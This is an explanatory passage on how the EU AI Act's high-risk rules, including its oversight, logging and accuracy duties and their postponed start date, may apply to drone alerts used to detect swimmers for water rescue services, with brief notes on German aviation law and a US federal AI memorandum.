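The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these as including AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls from people, to dispatch emergency first response services, or to set priorities for dispatching them. The examples given are police, firefighters and medical aid, so the category could plausibly cover water rescue crews too.

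Whether a drone alert falls under this entry depends on what the supplier intends it to do. Software that selects which boat to send or ranks incidents in a dispatch queue very probably does. An alert that only prompts a lifeguard on a tower to look at a swimmer probably doesn't.

A system like SAIL is harder to classify. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including some that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The supplier could argue that this covers a system that only flags something for a person, who then decides. But the exemption also requires that the system not materially influence the outcome, and an alert may be the only reason a crew goes out. A service that connects alerts to its dispatch desk should plan for the high-risk rules unless it gets legal advice that they don't apply.

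The rules require suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. The service using the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and must generally keep the system's logs for at least six months. Suppliers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, so a buyer has good reason to ask for results in glare and waves.

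An operator who confirms 100 alerts an hour with one click each would be providing poor human oversight. The requirement to let people override the output also does little about missed casualties, because a miss produces no output to override.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. A service should check the current consolidated text before signing a contract. Whichever date applies, it can write the requirements for testing, logs and oversight into the contract now.

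Aviation law may separately require human oversight. Von Beesten and colleagues explain that in Germany a qualified remote pilot must supervise a rescue drone flying out of sight and be able to intervene. This makes the pilot responsible for the flight, but not for judging whether the software has missed a swimmer.

In the United States, a 2025 Office of Management and Budget memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI presumes that AI is "high-impact" if it serves safety-critical functions in areas including emergency services. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it and keep it under human oversight. These rules could apply to a Coast Guard search system, but not to one that a beach town buys for its own lifeguards.
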